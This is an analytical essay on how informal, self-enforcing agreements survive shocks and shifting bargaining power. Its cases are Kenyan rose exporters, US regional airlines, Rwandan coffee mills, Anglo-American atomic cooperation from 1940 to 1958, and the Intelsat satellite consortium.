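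The true value could be much higher than the minimum, since a party that turns down €600 might also have turned down €6,000. But if a relationship is already at its limit, an unexpectedly high auction price should force the parties to trade fewer roses. If the price is 10% higher than expected, they would have to trade about 10% less to keep the temptation the same. A relationship with value to spare would not need to change.

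In the weeks of greatest temptation, a 10% higher auction price went with about 9% fewer roses traded, although the margin of error runs from about 2% to 17%. The agreed price did not clearly change, and relationships were no more likely to end when auction prices were high. This suggests that many relationships were close to the edge of their self-enforcing range, and that the parties stayed inside it by putting less at risk. Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel similarly lowers its price in a boom.

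The customs records show only relationships that had already formed. In their later review, Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that such high values are not a sign of a healthy market. They suggest that many useful direct trades never start because the relationship would not be valuable enough to keep both sides from cheating.

### Deliveries during the election violence

Kenya held a disputed presidential election at the end of December 2007, and ethnic violence broke out in several regions in January 2008. Exporters in those regions lost half their workers on average and could replace very few of them. None of the 74 exporters that Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed had expected this.

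Exporters in the affected regions cut their auction sales by about half but their direct deliveries by only about 17%, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. They also tried to keep their workers, for instance by setting up camps for those under threat. Firms that sold only at auction lost a larger share of their workers than firms that sold only to direct buyers. The difference was about 40 percentage points after adjusting for the firms' location, workforce and other characteristics. But that estimate is based on only 42 firms, and without most of those adjustments the difference is 17 points and statistically uncertain.

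The exporters could not supply every direct buyer in full, and they favoured relationships of intermediate age. Deliveries as a share of each relationship's normal volume rose with the number of past shipments up to about 500 and then fell. Macchiavello and Morjaria's estimates imply that an exporter would deliver about 30 percentage points more of the normal volume to a buyer it had supplied 500 times than to one it had supplied 100 or 900 times. They found no such pattern in the regions without violence.

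They explain this pattern as exporters protecting their reputations. A new relationship is not yet worth much, so the exporter has little reason to make costly efforts for it. After a few hundred shipments the relationship is valuable, but the buyer still has some doubt and might take a missed delivery as a sign that the exporter is unreliable. After many more shipments, the buyer has little doubt left and will blame the violence, so the exporter can miss a delivery without harming its reputation.

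Within a given relationship, the estimated value rose by about 6% for each 10% increase in the number of past shipments, which also supports the idea that buyers learn about exporters over time. But it is hard to tell whether the oldest buyers received less because they trusted the exporter or because they had an informal understanding that they would help in a crisis. Macchiavello and Morjaria doubt that such informal insurance drove the exporters' choices, partly because exporters should then have had the most leeway to cut deliveries in their most valuable relationships, whereas deliveries generally increased with a relationship's value. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions had passed 500 shipments, so the evidence that deliveries fell in the oldest relationships comes from a fairly small group.

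Most relationships survived, partly because the violence was short. In the affected regions, 16 of 94 ended before the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Relationships were more likely to continue when the exporter had delivered more.

### Why the parties did not change the price

Prices in direct relationships barely moved in January 2008, even when buyers badly needed roses. If a relationship is at its limit, a promise to pay extra on delivery is not believable, because the higher price gives the buyer more to gain by not paying. One exporter made a similar point when he told Macchiavello and Morjaria that linking the agreed price to the auction price would make no difference, because exporters have to trust buyers too.

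The parties were more flexible about timing. Before the next presidential election, in 2013, exporters with direct buyers increased their shipments in case violence broke out again. Ice retailers could not change the price either, because the manufacturer set it, so they offered credit instead. But coffee buyers often agreed to pay mills more when the world price rose. The parties in these trades can therefore renegotiate the price, quantity, timing or service, depending on which they can change without creating a new temptation to break the agreement.

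### American airlines after 2008

Airlines in the United States changed the scope of their agreements instead. Major airlines pay smaller regional airlines to fly some routes. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, a major airline may want its regional partner to give up a landing slot to a more important flight. The regional airline bears much of the cost of the delay, and the two cannot write a contract that covers every combination of storms and flights.

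Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2018), in *The Value of Relational Contracts in Outsourcing*, found that airlines do these favours mostly for their partners. On one day in February 2016, American Airlines gave up landing slots at New York's three airports 195 times. Independent regional partners got 80 of them, airlines outside its network got 16, and the rest went to American's own flights and the regional airlines it owned. When a partner cancels a flight to help a major airline, the major seems to repay the favour by counting that flight towards the minimum the partner must fly to earn its fee.

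Gil and colleagues then used the same reasoning as the rose study. A regional airline whose routes have bad weather must do more favours for its major airline partner, so if it keeps doing them, the relationship must be worth more. The 2008 financial crisis reduced what the major airlines could earn from their routes. If the value of the relationship holds these agreements together, the partnerships whose routes had the worst weather should have lost the fewest routes.

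Of the routes that regional airlines flew for majors in late 2006, 59% were still with the same partner four years later. A route was about 15 percentage points more likely to survive if the partnership's routes averaged one standard deviation more snow, and 14 points more likely if they averaged one standard deviation more rain. Between 2003 and 2006, when there was no comparable shock, survival showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

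Routes were less likely to survive in partnerships with more freezing months, a result that supports Gil and colleagues' theory less clearly. They treat freezing months as a sign of clear skies, which would make the result consistent with their theory, but one could as easily have expected cold weather to cause more disruption.

Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2022), in *Relationships Under Stress*, the published version of the study, conclude that the airlines kept their informal agreements but narrowed them until they were credible again. With fewer routes, a regional airline has fewer costly favours to do, so a less valuable relationship can sustain the agreement. Some partnerships ended, though. The earlier version reports that the majors outsourced more flights after 2008 but concentrated their routes on fewer partners, so the number of partnerships fell sharply.

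### Why more competition did more damage in Rwanda

In Rwanda, competition between coffee mills weakened relationships, and nothing similar replaced them. Mills there buy coffee cherries from small farmers. A mill may also lend farmers money or supply fertiliser before the harvest, take cherries on credit during it, and help with other expenses afterwards. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020) surveyed mills and farmers for *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* and combined these practices into an index.

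Comparing areas with many mills to areas with few could be misleading, because investors choose where to build. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore used engineers' criteria for good mill sites, such as access to water. They compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but which had different numbers of good sites between 5 and 10 kilometres away. More good sites at that distance meant more competitors, but should not otherwise have affected the mill.

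One more mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, with similar declines in practices before, during and after the harvest. Farmers sold less coffee to mills overall and processed more of it at home, which earns a lower price, and their revenue fell by about 8%. These are the effects of adding one competitor to an average of six, so they do not suggest that farmers would be better off with a single mill.

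Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute the contrast with Sierra Leone to the fact that both sides can cheat in Rwanda. A farmer can take a mill's loan and then sell the cherries to another mill, and a mill can take cherries on credit and fail to pay. A new mill nearby makes the farmer more tempted to cheat. In Sierra Leone, only retailers give credit, so those who face more competition have a reason to offer fishing firms more of it.

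The size and length of the loans also matter. An ice retailer typically risks the price of one order for a few days and can stop supplying a firm that doesn't pay, while a Rwandan mill may wait months to learn whether a farmer will sell it the harvest.

The ice retailers and the coffee mills probably also differed in how much they had left to share. The retailers earned the same commission on each bag as before, and their daily revenue rose by about 13% because firms placed larger orders, so they could afford to offer credit. Each Rwandan mill processed less coffee at a higher cost per kilogram, so it had less to offer farmers. Relationships weakened even with farmers who could not reach the competing mill, which suggests that the mills' lower profits damaged relationships separately from the farmers' option of selling elsewhere. In terms of the pooled condition, the parties' joint gain from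 cooperating seems to have shrunk in the coffee trade but not in the ice trade.

It also matters where the competition arises. In Sierra Leone, the new ice factories competed with the original manufacturer, while would-be competitors to the retailers who dealt with the fishing firms disappeared within months. In Rwanda, the new mills competed directly for the farmers. With only two cases, from different countries and trades, it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Evidence from other industries is mixed. In their review, Macchiavello and Morjaria report that German carmakers and their suppliers trust each other more where more suppliers compete, but that in the garment trade closer relationships tend to go with fewer suppliers.

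### When the stakes are very large

All these relationships consist of many small transactions. The average rose exporter and buyer had traded with each other about 310 times, and a typical ice order cost less than $100. Such relationships can withstand temptations of the usual size, but this is weak evidence that they would withstand a single opportunity to gain far more.

The average rose relationship is estimated to be worth about four weeks' sales. It would have to be worth almost 14 times as much to deter a party that could gain a full year's sales by cheating once. Nobody in the rose trade faced such a temptation, so we can't tell from the records how many would have resisted it. Some coffee mills did face very large price surprises, and more of them defaulted.

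Parties may also be unable to save their agreements in these ways when the stakes are very large. Rose traders could exchange fewer roses for a week, and an airline could drop a few routes. If most of the gain comes from one indivisible thing, the parties may have no smaller deal to agree on instead. The fishing firms and ice retailers had time to repair their relationships because both were still in business a few months later and still needed each other, but a party that gains enough by leaving may never need its old partner again.

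A good record is less reassuring when the gain from cheating is unusually large. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's model, an unreliable exporter has the same chance of failing in every period, so each successful delivery makes the buyer a little more confident. But a partner who would cheat only for an enormous gain can behave perfectly through hundreds of small transactions and have the same record as one who would never cheat.

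## Britain and the United States: atomic cooperation from 1940 to 1958

Between 1940 and 1958, Britain and the United States exchanged atomic research, stopped, started again, stopped again, and finally signed the treaty under which they still share weapon designs. How much each country needed the other changed quickly. British scientists were ahead in 1941, but by the end of 1942 senior American officials thought they could manage without them.

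### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than the tons others had assumed. A British committee code-named MAUD followed this up and concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though very costly. American work had also begun, but according to Andrew Brown it lacked the urgency and coherence of the British project.

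Britain was ahead in the physics but lacked the industrial capacity of the United States. The MAUD committee thought Britain could build pilot plants but that the full-scale ones would have to be in America. Working alone, Britain would probably not have a bomb before the war ended, and the United States would take longer to build one.

Britain's main bargaining asset was information, which it could not take back once shared. Churchill at first wanted "something very definite in return" for scientific secrets, meaning an America much closer to entering the war. But in the autumn of 1940 Henry Tizard led a mission to Washington with instructions to tell the Americans everything, and one of its members described the MAUD Committee's work. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) calls the mission a rare example of unconditional sharing. Sharing the secrets this way, like paying a lump sum in advance, gave the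 Americans no reason to keep cooperating.

On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries' efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied coolly two months later that he and his advisers were considering the matter. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep the work secret, and feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Lee counts the reply among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the Americans, although Churchill may not have been turning down a real partnership. In *Churchill's Bomb*, a Physics Today review of Graham Farmelo's book, the reviewer suspects that some readers will not share Farmelo's view that the letter proposed a joint project.

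The delay mattered more because Britain lost its lead. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Americans put far more money and people into the project. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should take advantage of it quickly.

### The Americans stop sharing

Churchill had already proposed in June 1942 that the two countries pool their information and share the results equally. Lee writes that Roosevelt was no longer interested, though Churchill came away believing that he would cooperate. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), however, the two leaders agreed to share information without restriction but put nothing in writing, so the Americans in charge of the project could either not know of the policy or pretend not to.

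That December James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific leaders, considered the consequences of a break with Britain. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes his letter to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. Conant thought the only good reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so he thought it had no wartime use for American knowledge of how to make them.

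Conant also considered how the other side might retaliate. Canada might withhold heavy water, which some reactors need, but he thought the project could continue. Losing Canadian uranium ore would be more serious until the Americans were sure of their own supplies, because their high-grade ore from the Belgian Congo was not enough for the whole project. He decided that the United States could accept these risks. In effect he was checking the American side of the condition for keeping an agreement, by weighing the gain in secrecy from restricting exchange against the loss of future British help, which he expected to be small.

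In *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for at least $315 million and for clear instructions on what to tell the British. Roosevelt agreed to give them only information they could use during the war. By February 1943 Britain was receiving even less than that. Churchill (1943) complained in a telegram to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". Withholding results in this way is a form of cheating in a research partnership, where each side would most like to receive results and send none.

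Britain stopped sending scientists to America, which slowed some of the work there, and the Americans then ended the exchange altogether. British officials estimated that building a bomb alone would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that a plant to separate uranium-235 could cost £50 million. Even with these resources, the bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised trying again to win back American cooperation.

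The Americans had much less to lose. Lee believes they would have built a bomb before Germany even without British help, though perhaps more slowly. In March 1943 Bush and Conant decided that the physicist James Chadwick and one or two other British scientists would be useful enough to justify telling them about the weapon's design. The usefulness of a few scientists fell well short of justifying a partnership between governments.

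### What Britain gained and paid at Quebec

In August 1943 Roosevelt overrode his advisers' reluctance and signed the *Quebec Agreement* with Churchill. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving anyone else information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials.

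The terms on information were less generous than they first appear. Scientists in the two countries could exchange all research information if they worked on the same part of the project. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements if they helped finish the bomb sooner. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, used this clause to withhold engineering knowledge, his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article. Groves kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium.

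Britain also made what amounted to two side payments. It let the American president decide what industrial and commercial benefits it would receive after the war. And, according to Lee, Roosevelt restored cooperation in return for Churchill's consent to an American commander for the Normandy landings. If so, Britain kept the atomic relationship going with a concession from outside it. Allies fighting a war together may be able to use such concessions to sustain an agreement that would fail on its own.

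About 30 British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, and nearly a third of the long-term members led research groups there. Still, Skinner (2019), in *The Development of Nuclear Military Strategy and Anglo-American Relations, 1939*, argues that the two countries cooperated over science and resources but their governments never had a special partnership. The British took home a good deal of knowledge, including much about plutonium. This improved Britain's outside option, since it could later build its own bomb with less help.

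Britain's veto over the use of atomic bombs gave it only weak protection, because the United States held the bombs. A British refusal could have embarrassed the United States or damaged the alliance, but it could not have physically stopped an attack. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945, so the veto was not tested then.

### A promise for after the war

Another weakness of the Quebec Agreement was that its stated purpose would disappear when the war ended. Roosevelt and Churchill tried to address this at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic project.) Under the note, full collaboration for both military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it.

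Very few people knew about this promise. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written six days later, Bush said he was "much disturbed" that Roosevelt seemed to have settled post-war relations with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question. Roosevelt died the following April. According to a footnote in the State Department's published text of Roosevelt and Churchill's note, the responsible American officials then had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

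In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed another memorandum, which called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what it meant. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the State Department's summary of the dispute. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project voluntarily and was now entitled to help with its reactors. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science, and that nobody had told him the phrase covered the design and operation of plants.

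American officials had two other objections. The United Nations Charter might require them to publish any new agreement, which could disrupt negotiations on international control of atomic energy. They also disliked the idea of plutonium plants in Britain, where the plants would be exposed to attack in another war.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It barred officials from giving other countries "restricted data", such as how to make the material for a bomb. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been using.

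By then the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the plants to make more. Britain could build its own, but more slowly and at greater cost than with American help. A break would set Britain back years but deprive the Americans of little except access to British-controlled ore. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues that October that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In January 1947 the government formally decided to build one. Lee describes the British programme as both insurance against American unreliability and a way to make Britain a more attractive partner.

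### Uranium and the veto

Britain and the United States kept cooperating on uranium despite the McMahon Act. In July 1946, the month the House of Representatives passed the Act, they agreed to divide all new ore equally. Britain had no plants to use its half and built up a large stockpile, while the American programme ran short of ore.

Attlee had complained that the Americans were keen to cooperate on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less keen to cooperate on information, which benefited Britain. The ore shortage gave him some bargaining power. In November 1947 the Americans decided to reopen negotiations. Arneson lists their aims: to clear up the wartime agreements, obtain the British stockpile, get a satisfactory share of the ore from the Belgian Congo, limit future storage in Britain to what British projects could use, and win British support for buying uranium from South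 Africa.

The result was the modus vivendi, a temporary arrangement made in January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's veto over the use of American bombs. The United States began to receive most of the available uranium, and British stocks fell to what Britain needed for current work. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed. In practice, they shared less than Britain wanted.

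The modus vivendi took the form of minutes of a committee meeting. According to an American official's speaking notes in the State Department papers, this was convenient because an informal, interim arrangement did not need Senate approval. It was also easy to abandon. When a member of Parliament asked in October 1949 what atomic agreements Britain had with its allies, the minister answered that there were no formal ones, only arrangements made "from time to time" (Hansard, 1949).

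Britain seems to have given up its bargaining power for little in return. It lost little by holding back ore it could not yet use, and the Americans urgently wanted that ore. But Britain could not easily risk the wider relationship, because the United States had abruptly ended its wartime aid and the British government was increasingly worried about the Soviet Union. The veto was also of doubtful use against a partner that held all the bombs. Once the stockpile had gone to America, Britain could not use it to make the Americans honour a generous reading of the nine areas.

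Either government could build its own bombs without breaking this agreement. Later in 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, reported as a discovery that Britain was developing atomic weapons. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, told the Secretary of Defense that he did not think the British had broken the January arrangements. The disagreement over what each side owed the other was now narrower, mainly because each had promised less.

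### Why British bombs brought the Americans back

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect by keeping secrets from Britain. But early in 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had been on the British team at Los Alamos and had given the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. His arrest made it much harder to argue for sharing more information with Britain.

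Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Churchill, prime minister again, hoped it would impress the Americans enough to restore the wartime relationship. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful type of weapon, so Britain was still years behind. One congressman said exchanging information with the British would be like "trading a horse for a rabbit".

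After the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion in 1953, Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1954 to allow more cooperation with countries that had made significant progress of their own. A limited agreement with Britain followed in 1955. Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, considers the two air forces' own ties essential to understanding the politics. Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956, and from 1957 a separate programme supplied American bombs for British aircraft until Britain had enough of its own.

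In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design, and a more powerful test followed in April 1958. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapon designs, nuclear materials and technology. Congress had just changed the law again, reserving the most sensitive design information for allies that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons and therefore needed the help least.

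A better outside option usually makes an agreement harder to keep, but British bombs also changed what the two countries could gain together. Suppose that full exchange is worth 20 a year to them jointly, that the United States would get 15 on its own and Britain 3, and that their total temptation to cheat is 10. At a discount factor of 0.8, the joint gain of 2 a year is worth 8, so no agreement will hold. Then Britain builds its own hydrogen bomb and its outside option rises to 6. If exchange were still worth 20, the two would now do better apart. But if exchange is now worth 26, the joint gain is 5 a year, which is worth 20, twice the temptation to cheat, so an agreement can hold.

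Three changes could have raised the value of exchange in this way. Britain now had designs and test results to offer. American secrecy no longer kept the bomb from Britain, so the United States gave up less by sharing. And both countries could avoid duplicating research while the Soviet Union was catching up. Lee adds that once Britain had shown it could build the weapons, the Americans wanted as much control as possible over how it might use them. Britain could withhold that influence only once it had bombs.

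In 1958 Britain could have continued alone, but it could hardly have afforded to and would have fallen further behind in weapon design. The United States could certainly have done so, but would have lost some influence over British weapons and the benefit of British work. Britain still gained more from the agreement, which its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called "the Great Prize".

The effect of the British tests is hard to separate from that of the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and many Americans feared they were falling behind. Later that month, about two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, Eisenhower promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. The test cannot have caused the promise, though the Americans already knew that Britain was close. Skinner gives weight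 to both factors, arguing that geopolitical change pushed the United States to look for a nuclear partner and that it chose the one that had reached some maturity in hydrogen bombs.

### Ignorance, spies and changes of leader

Several historians explain the break of 1946 with little reference to how much each country needed the other. Congress may have cut Britain off by accident. Roosevelt had never told Congress about the Quebec Agreement, and when members voted on the McMahon Act they did not know that the United States had promised Britain anything. Congress's atomic energy committee first heard a summary of the agreement in May 1947.

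Secrecy helps explain why the Act made no exception for Britain. But Truman's officials refused to share plant designs in April 1946, more than three months before the Act became law. When the congressional committee learned of the wartime promises, the American government negotiated for the ore and an end to the old agreement rather than trying to restore full exchange. Congress left the main restrictions in place until 1954.

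Spy scandals fit the timing in 1946 rather better. In February newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked in the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal. The news strengthened the case for tight controls while senators were discussing the bill. Yet the Americans had restricted exchange in the winter of 1942–43, when they knew of no such spies. Conant was already worried about secrecy then, but he also argued that Britain had little to contribute. By 1958 the Americans knew about Fuchs's spying, but they still shared their designs with Britain.

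In *Nuclear Rivals*, Paul puts more emphasis on the change of leaders in 1945, when Roosevelt died and Churchill lost office. The wartime promises depended heavily on the two men, as the missing copy of the Hyde Park note shows. But Roosevelt himself had approved the restrictions of December 1942. Churchill's return to power in 1951 did not restore the partnership, and neither did Eisenhower's election the next year, although Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act was a mistake. British officials told Baylis that a significant number of American scientists, officials and politicians agreed and worked with them to repeal the Act. Sympathetic leaders probably made it easier to restore the partnership, but they were in office for five years before it was fully restored.

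*The Origins of Non-Proliferation (Grand) Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, argues that American policy did not start afresh in 1945. The events of 1942–43 support this, as does Lee's discussion of Skinner's work, in which the McMahon Act put into law a restrictive policy that the two leaders had softened at their wartime summits.

The uranium negotiations are the best evidence that mutual need mattered. In 1947 the Americans were short of ore and came back to negotiate, although the McMahon Act was still in force, the spy cases were recent and Truman was still president. Need seems to explain why they returned. They could offer only the exchange that the law permitted, and domestic politics explains much of that limit. The Soviet test of 1949 made secrecy less valuable, but the Act may have delayed the repair of the relationship for several years afterwards.

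The Quebec Agreement is the hardest event to explain by need alone. In the summer of 1943, American scientists were pulling further ahead and their leaders wanted only a few British specialists, but Roosevelt gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb. He may have thought that British goodwill in the rest of the war justified this concession, in which case the self-enforcing range has to account for the whole alliance. Or he may simply have given way to Churchill, who had been pressing him and Hopkins for months.

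## Intelsat: a satellite network owned by many states

The United States also led the world in communications satellites in the early 1960s, but it shared them far more readily than it had shared atomic research. In August 1964 it founded Intelsat with 13 other members, as an organisation that built and owned a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Each member's share depended on how much it used the network. The members kept Intelsat until 2001, and by then the heaviest users had other ways to send their traffic.

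### Why the leader shared

The United States could have built the network alone. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to run the American side, and Comsat raised $200 million from investors. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Comsat had ordered the first satellite before any other country signed. But the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* had already committed the United States to building the system "in cooperation with other countries". Forethought found no sign that other countries had put much pressure on the Americans to do so.

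The United States wanted a global satellite network partly because of the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He chose two projects, the moon landing and a global satellite network. The government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. Left alone, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private network mainly for the profitable traffic between the United States and Europe.

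The Americans also needed other countries' help. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and radio frequencies were allocated by an international body in which every country had one vote. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, adds that the United States hoped richer countries would share the cost. Much of what the United States wanted could come only from its partners, whereas in 1942 James Conant had thought Britain had little left to offer the atomic project.

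European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. By joining Intelsat, they got satellite service, a share of the profits, free access to its inventions and technical data, and a say in how it was run. Their companies could also claim a proportionate share of the contracts when their bids were as good as anyone else's.

### Shares, votes and use

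In 1964 the founders signed temporary terms, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which Britain published two years later. Each member paid a percentage of the estimated $200 million cost and owned the same percentage of the satellites, with votes to match. The United States' share, based on forecasts of telephone traffic, was about 61%. New members could take at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. (Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but that does not fit its statement that the share could never fall below 50.5%.)

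With more than half the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block anything it disliked. On 14 important subjects, such as the type of satellite and the budget, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. But if the members could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could no longer delay the launch.

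Comsat held the American share and also managed the whole network. The allies accepted this partly because the agreement required a conference on permanent terms, with a report due by 1 January 1969, and everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink by then. This was a form of backloading, since Europe accepted weak terms at first in return for a better bargaining position later. The Americans got speed and control over the early decisions, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the equator and can cover almost the whole world with three satellites. The first went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

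Intelsat had 68 members when talks on permanent terms opened in February 1969. The talks produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use of the network |
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 40% |
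| American veto | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition of up to six years |
| Rival international satellites | Ruled out by a verbal understanding | Allowed after consultation |

The United States lost its veto because of an unusual voting rule. A major decision by the governors who ran Intelsat needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes each held. Even with 40% of the votes, the American governor could block a decision only if at least three others also withheld their support.

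Members that used the network more had to invest more, and in return they received a larger share of the profits and votes. A member that moved its traffic elsewhere lost influence but also had less at stake. Members could leave on three months' notice and owed only their share of commitments Intelsat had already made. Their shares therefore did little to deter them from moving traffic elsewhere or leaving.

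### The clause on rival satellites

The hardest question in the negotiations was whether members could use other satellites. The United States wanted members to promise not to use them for international public services such as telephone calls. France and its supporters wanted to allow regional systems, partly because they thought too few of Intelsat's contracts went to companies outside the United States. The American case had weakened since 1964. Planners had once expected to need 20 to 50 satellites in lower orbits, which would have required many countries' money and coordination, but three geostationary ones were enough. The United States had also weakened its case by proposing separate satellites for its own domestic traffic.

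The compromise was Article XIV(d). It required a member planning to use separate satellites for international public services to consult Intelsat first, so that the new system would not interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause it "significant economic harm". The assembly of member governments then had six months to give its findings, which were only recommendations. The United States had wanted Intelsat's governors to have binding authority over rival systems. By the 1980s it held that it could ignore a negative finding as long as it had consulted in good faith.

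Intelsat could take a dispute to binding arbitration, but it would have struggled to show that a member that consulted and then went ahead had broken the clause. It could also expel a member that broke the agreement, but Schwartz thought expelling the United States would be "self-destructive" because it would disrupt communications around the world.

By the mid-1980s members had submitted six international systems to this process, including European, Arab and South-East Asian networks and Algeria's use of Soviet satellites. Intelsat cleared all six. It often reasoned that the traffic would otherwise have gone by land or that its own service would have been too expensive for the customers. It judged each plan separately and developed no consistent test for significant harm.

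The clause still gave Intelsat warning of new competitors and time to resolve technical problems. It had more force in the United States, where Congress allowed the government to authorise a separate system only after meeting its obligations under Article XIV(d) (U.S. Code, 2011). American companies that hoped to compete with Intelsat therefore had to show it their business plans.

### The decision of 1984

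In 1983 and 1984 five American companies applied to sell satellite services to Europe or Latin America. Reagan (1984) declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* on 28 November that systems separate from Intelsat were "required in the national interest" and that the United States would consult Intelsat about them. His administration also barred the new systems from connecting to public telephone networks, to protect the business that brought in most of Intelsat's revenue.

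The United States had several reasons to change its mind. Intelsat charged the same price for a given service on every route, so revenue from busy routes helped to pay for quiet ones. Large American users could hope for cheaper or more specialised services elsewhere. They also had to buy Intelsat capacity through Comsat. According to the Cato Institute, even AT&T and the television networks could not deal with Intelsat directly.

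The United States also had less to lose from harming Intelsat than it had in 1964. Goodale, in *The New Cable-TV Act*, puts Comsat's share of the votes at 24% around the time of Reagan's decision. Suppose a new American system cost Intelsat $10 million in profit. With a 61% share, Comsat would have lost $6.1 million, but with 24% it would have lost only $2.4 million. The companies wanting to launch the new satellites would have borne none of this loss, because they owned no part of Intelsat. A government that signs such an agreement may therefore come under pressure from companies that gain nothing by keeping it.

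The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, conditionally approved the new systems in 1985. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello (1985) supported the decision but correctly doubted that the restrictions would keep the new systems out of public services for good.

### How the other members responded

Intelsat fought the new competition at first. Goldschmidt (1984), in *The Entry of New Satellite Carriers in International Communications*, traced much of the concern about the effect on developing countries to Intelsat's own claims that competitors would hurt it. But Intelsat then repeatedly found that competitors could carry more traffic without doing it significant harm. A State Department official attributed these findings to American pressure, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996),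 a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). By 1992 Intelsat accepted that its competitors could offer everything except basic telephone service. The FCC loosened its restrictions correspondingly and planned to remove the last of them by January 1997.

Some members resisted competition more effectively in their home markets. About 71% of the national telecommunications bodies that owned Intelsat also regulated their own markets. Competing satellite companies told GAO that some countries licensed only ground stations that used Intelsat's satellites, while others charged very high fees for the smaller dishes that private systems often used. A national telephone company could profit from blocking a competitor because it owned part of Intelsat and often the local ground stations.

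Undersea fibre-optic cables hurt Intelsat's telephone business more than other satellites did. The cables carry calls without the half-second delay and echo of a geostationary satellite. They reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. Comsat told GAO that its share of the international telephone market had fallen from about 34% in 1987–88 to about 25%. GAO could not find usable data on prices and costs, so it is hard to tell how much customers saved.

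Article XIV(d) covered only satellites, so members could move their calls to cables without consulting anyone. The national telephone companies that owned Intelsat also owned many of the cables. From 1971, American regulators protected Intelsat from this competition by requiring AT&T to use satellites and cables to a similar extent across the Atlantic. They dropped the rule in 1988, partly because they thought Intelsat no longer needed it.

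### The path to privatisation

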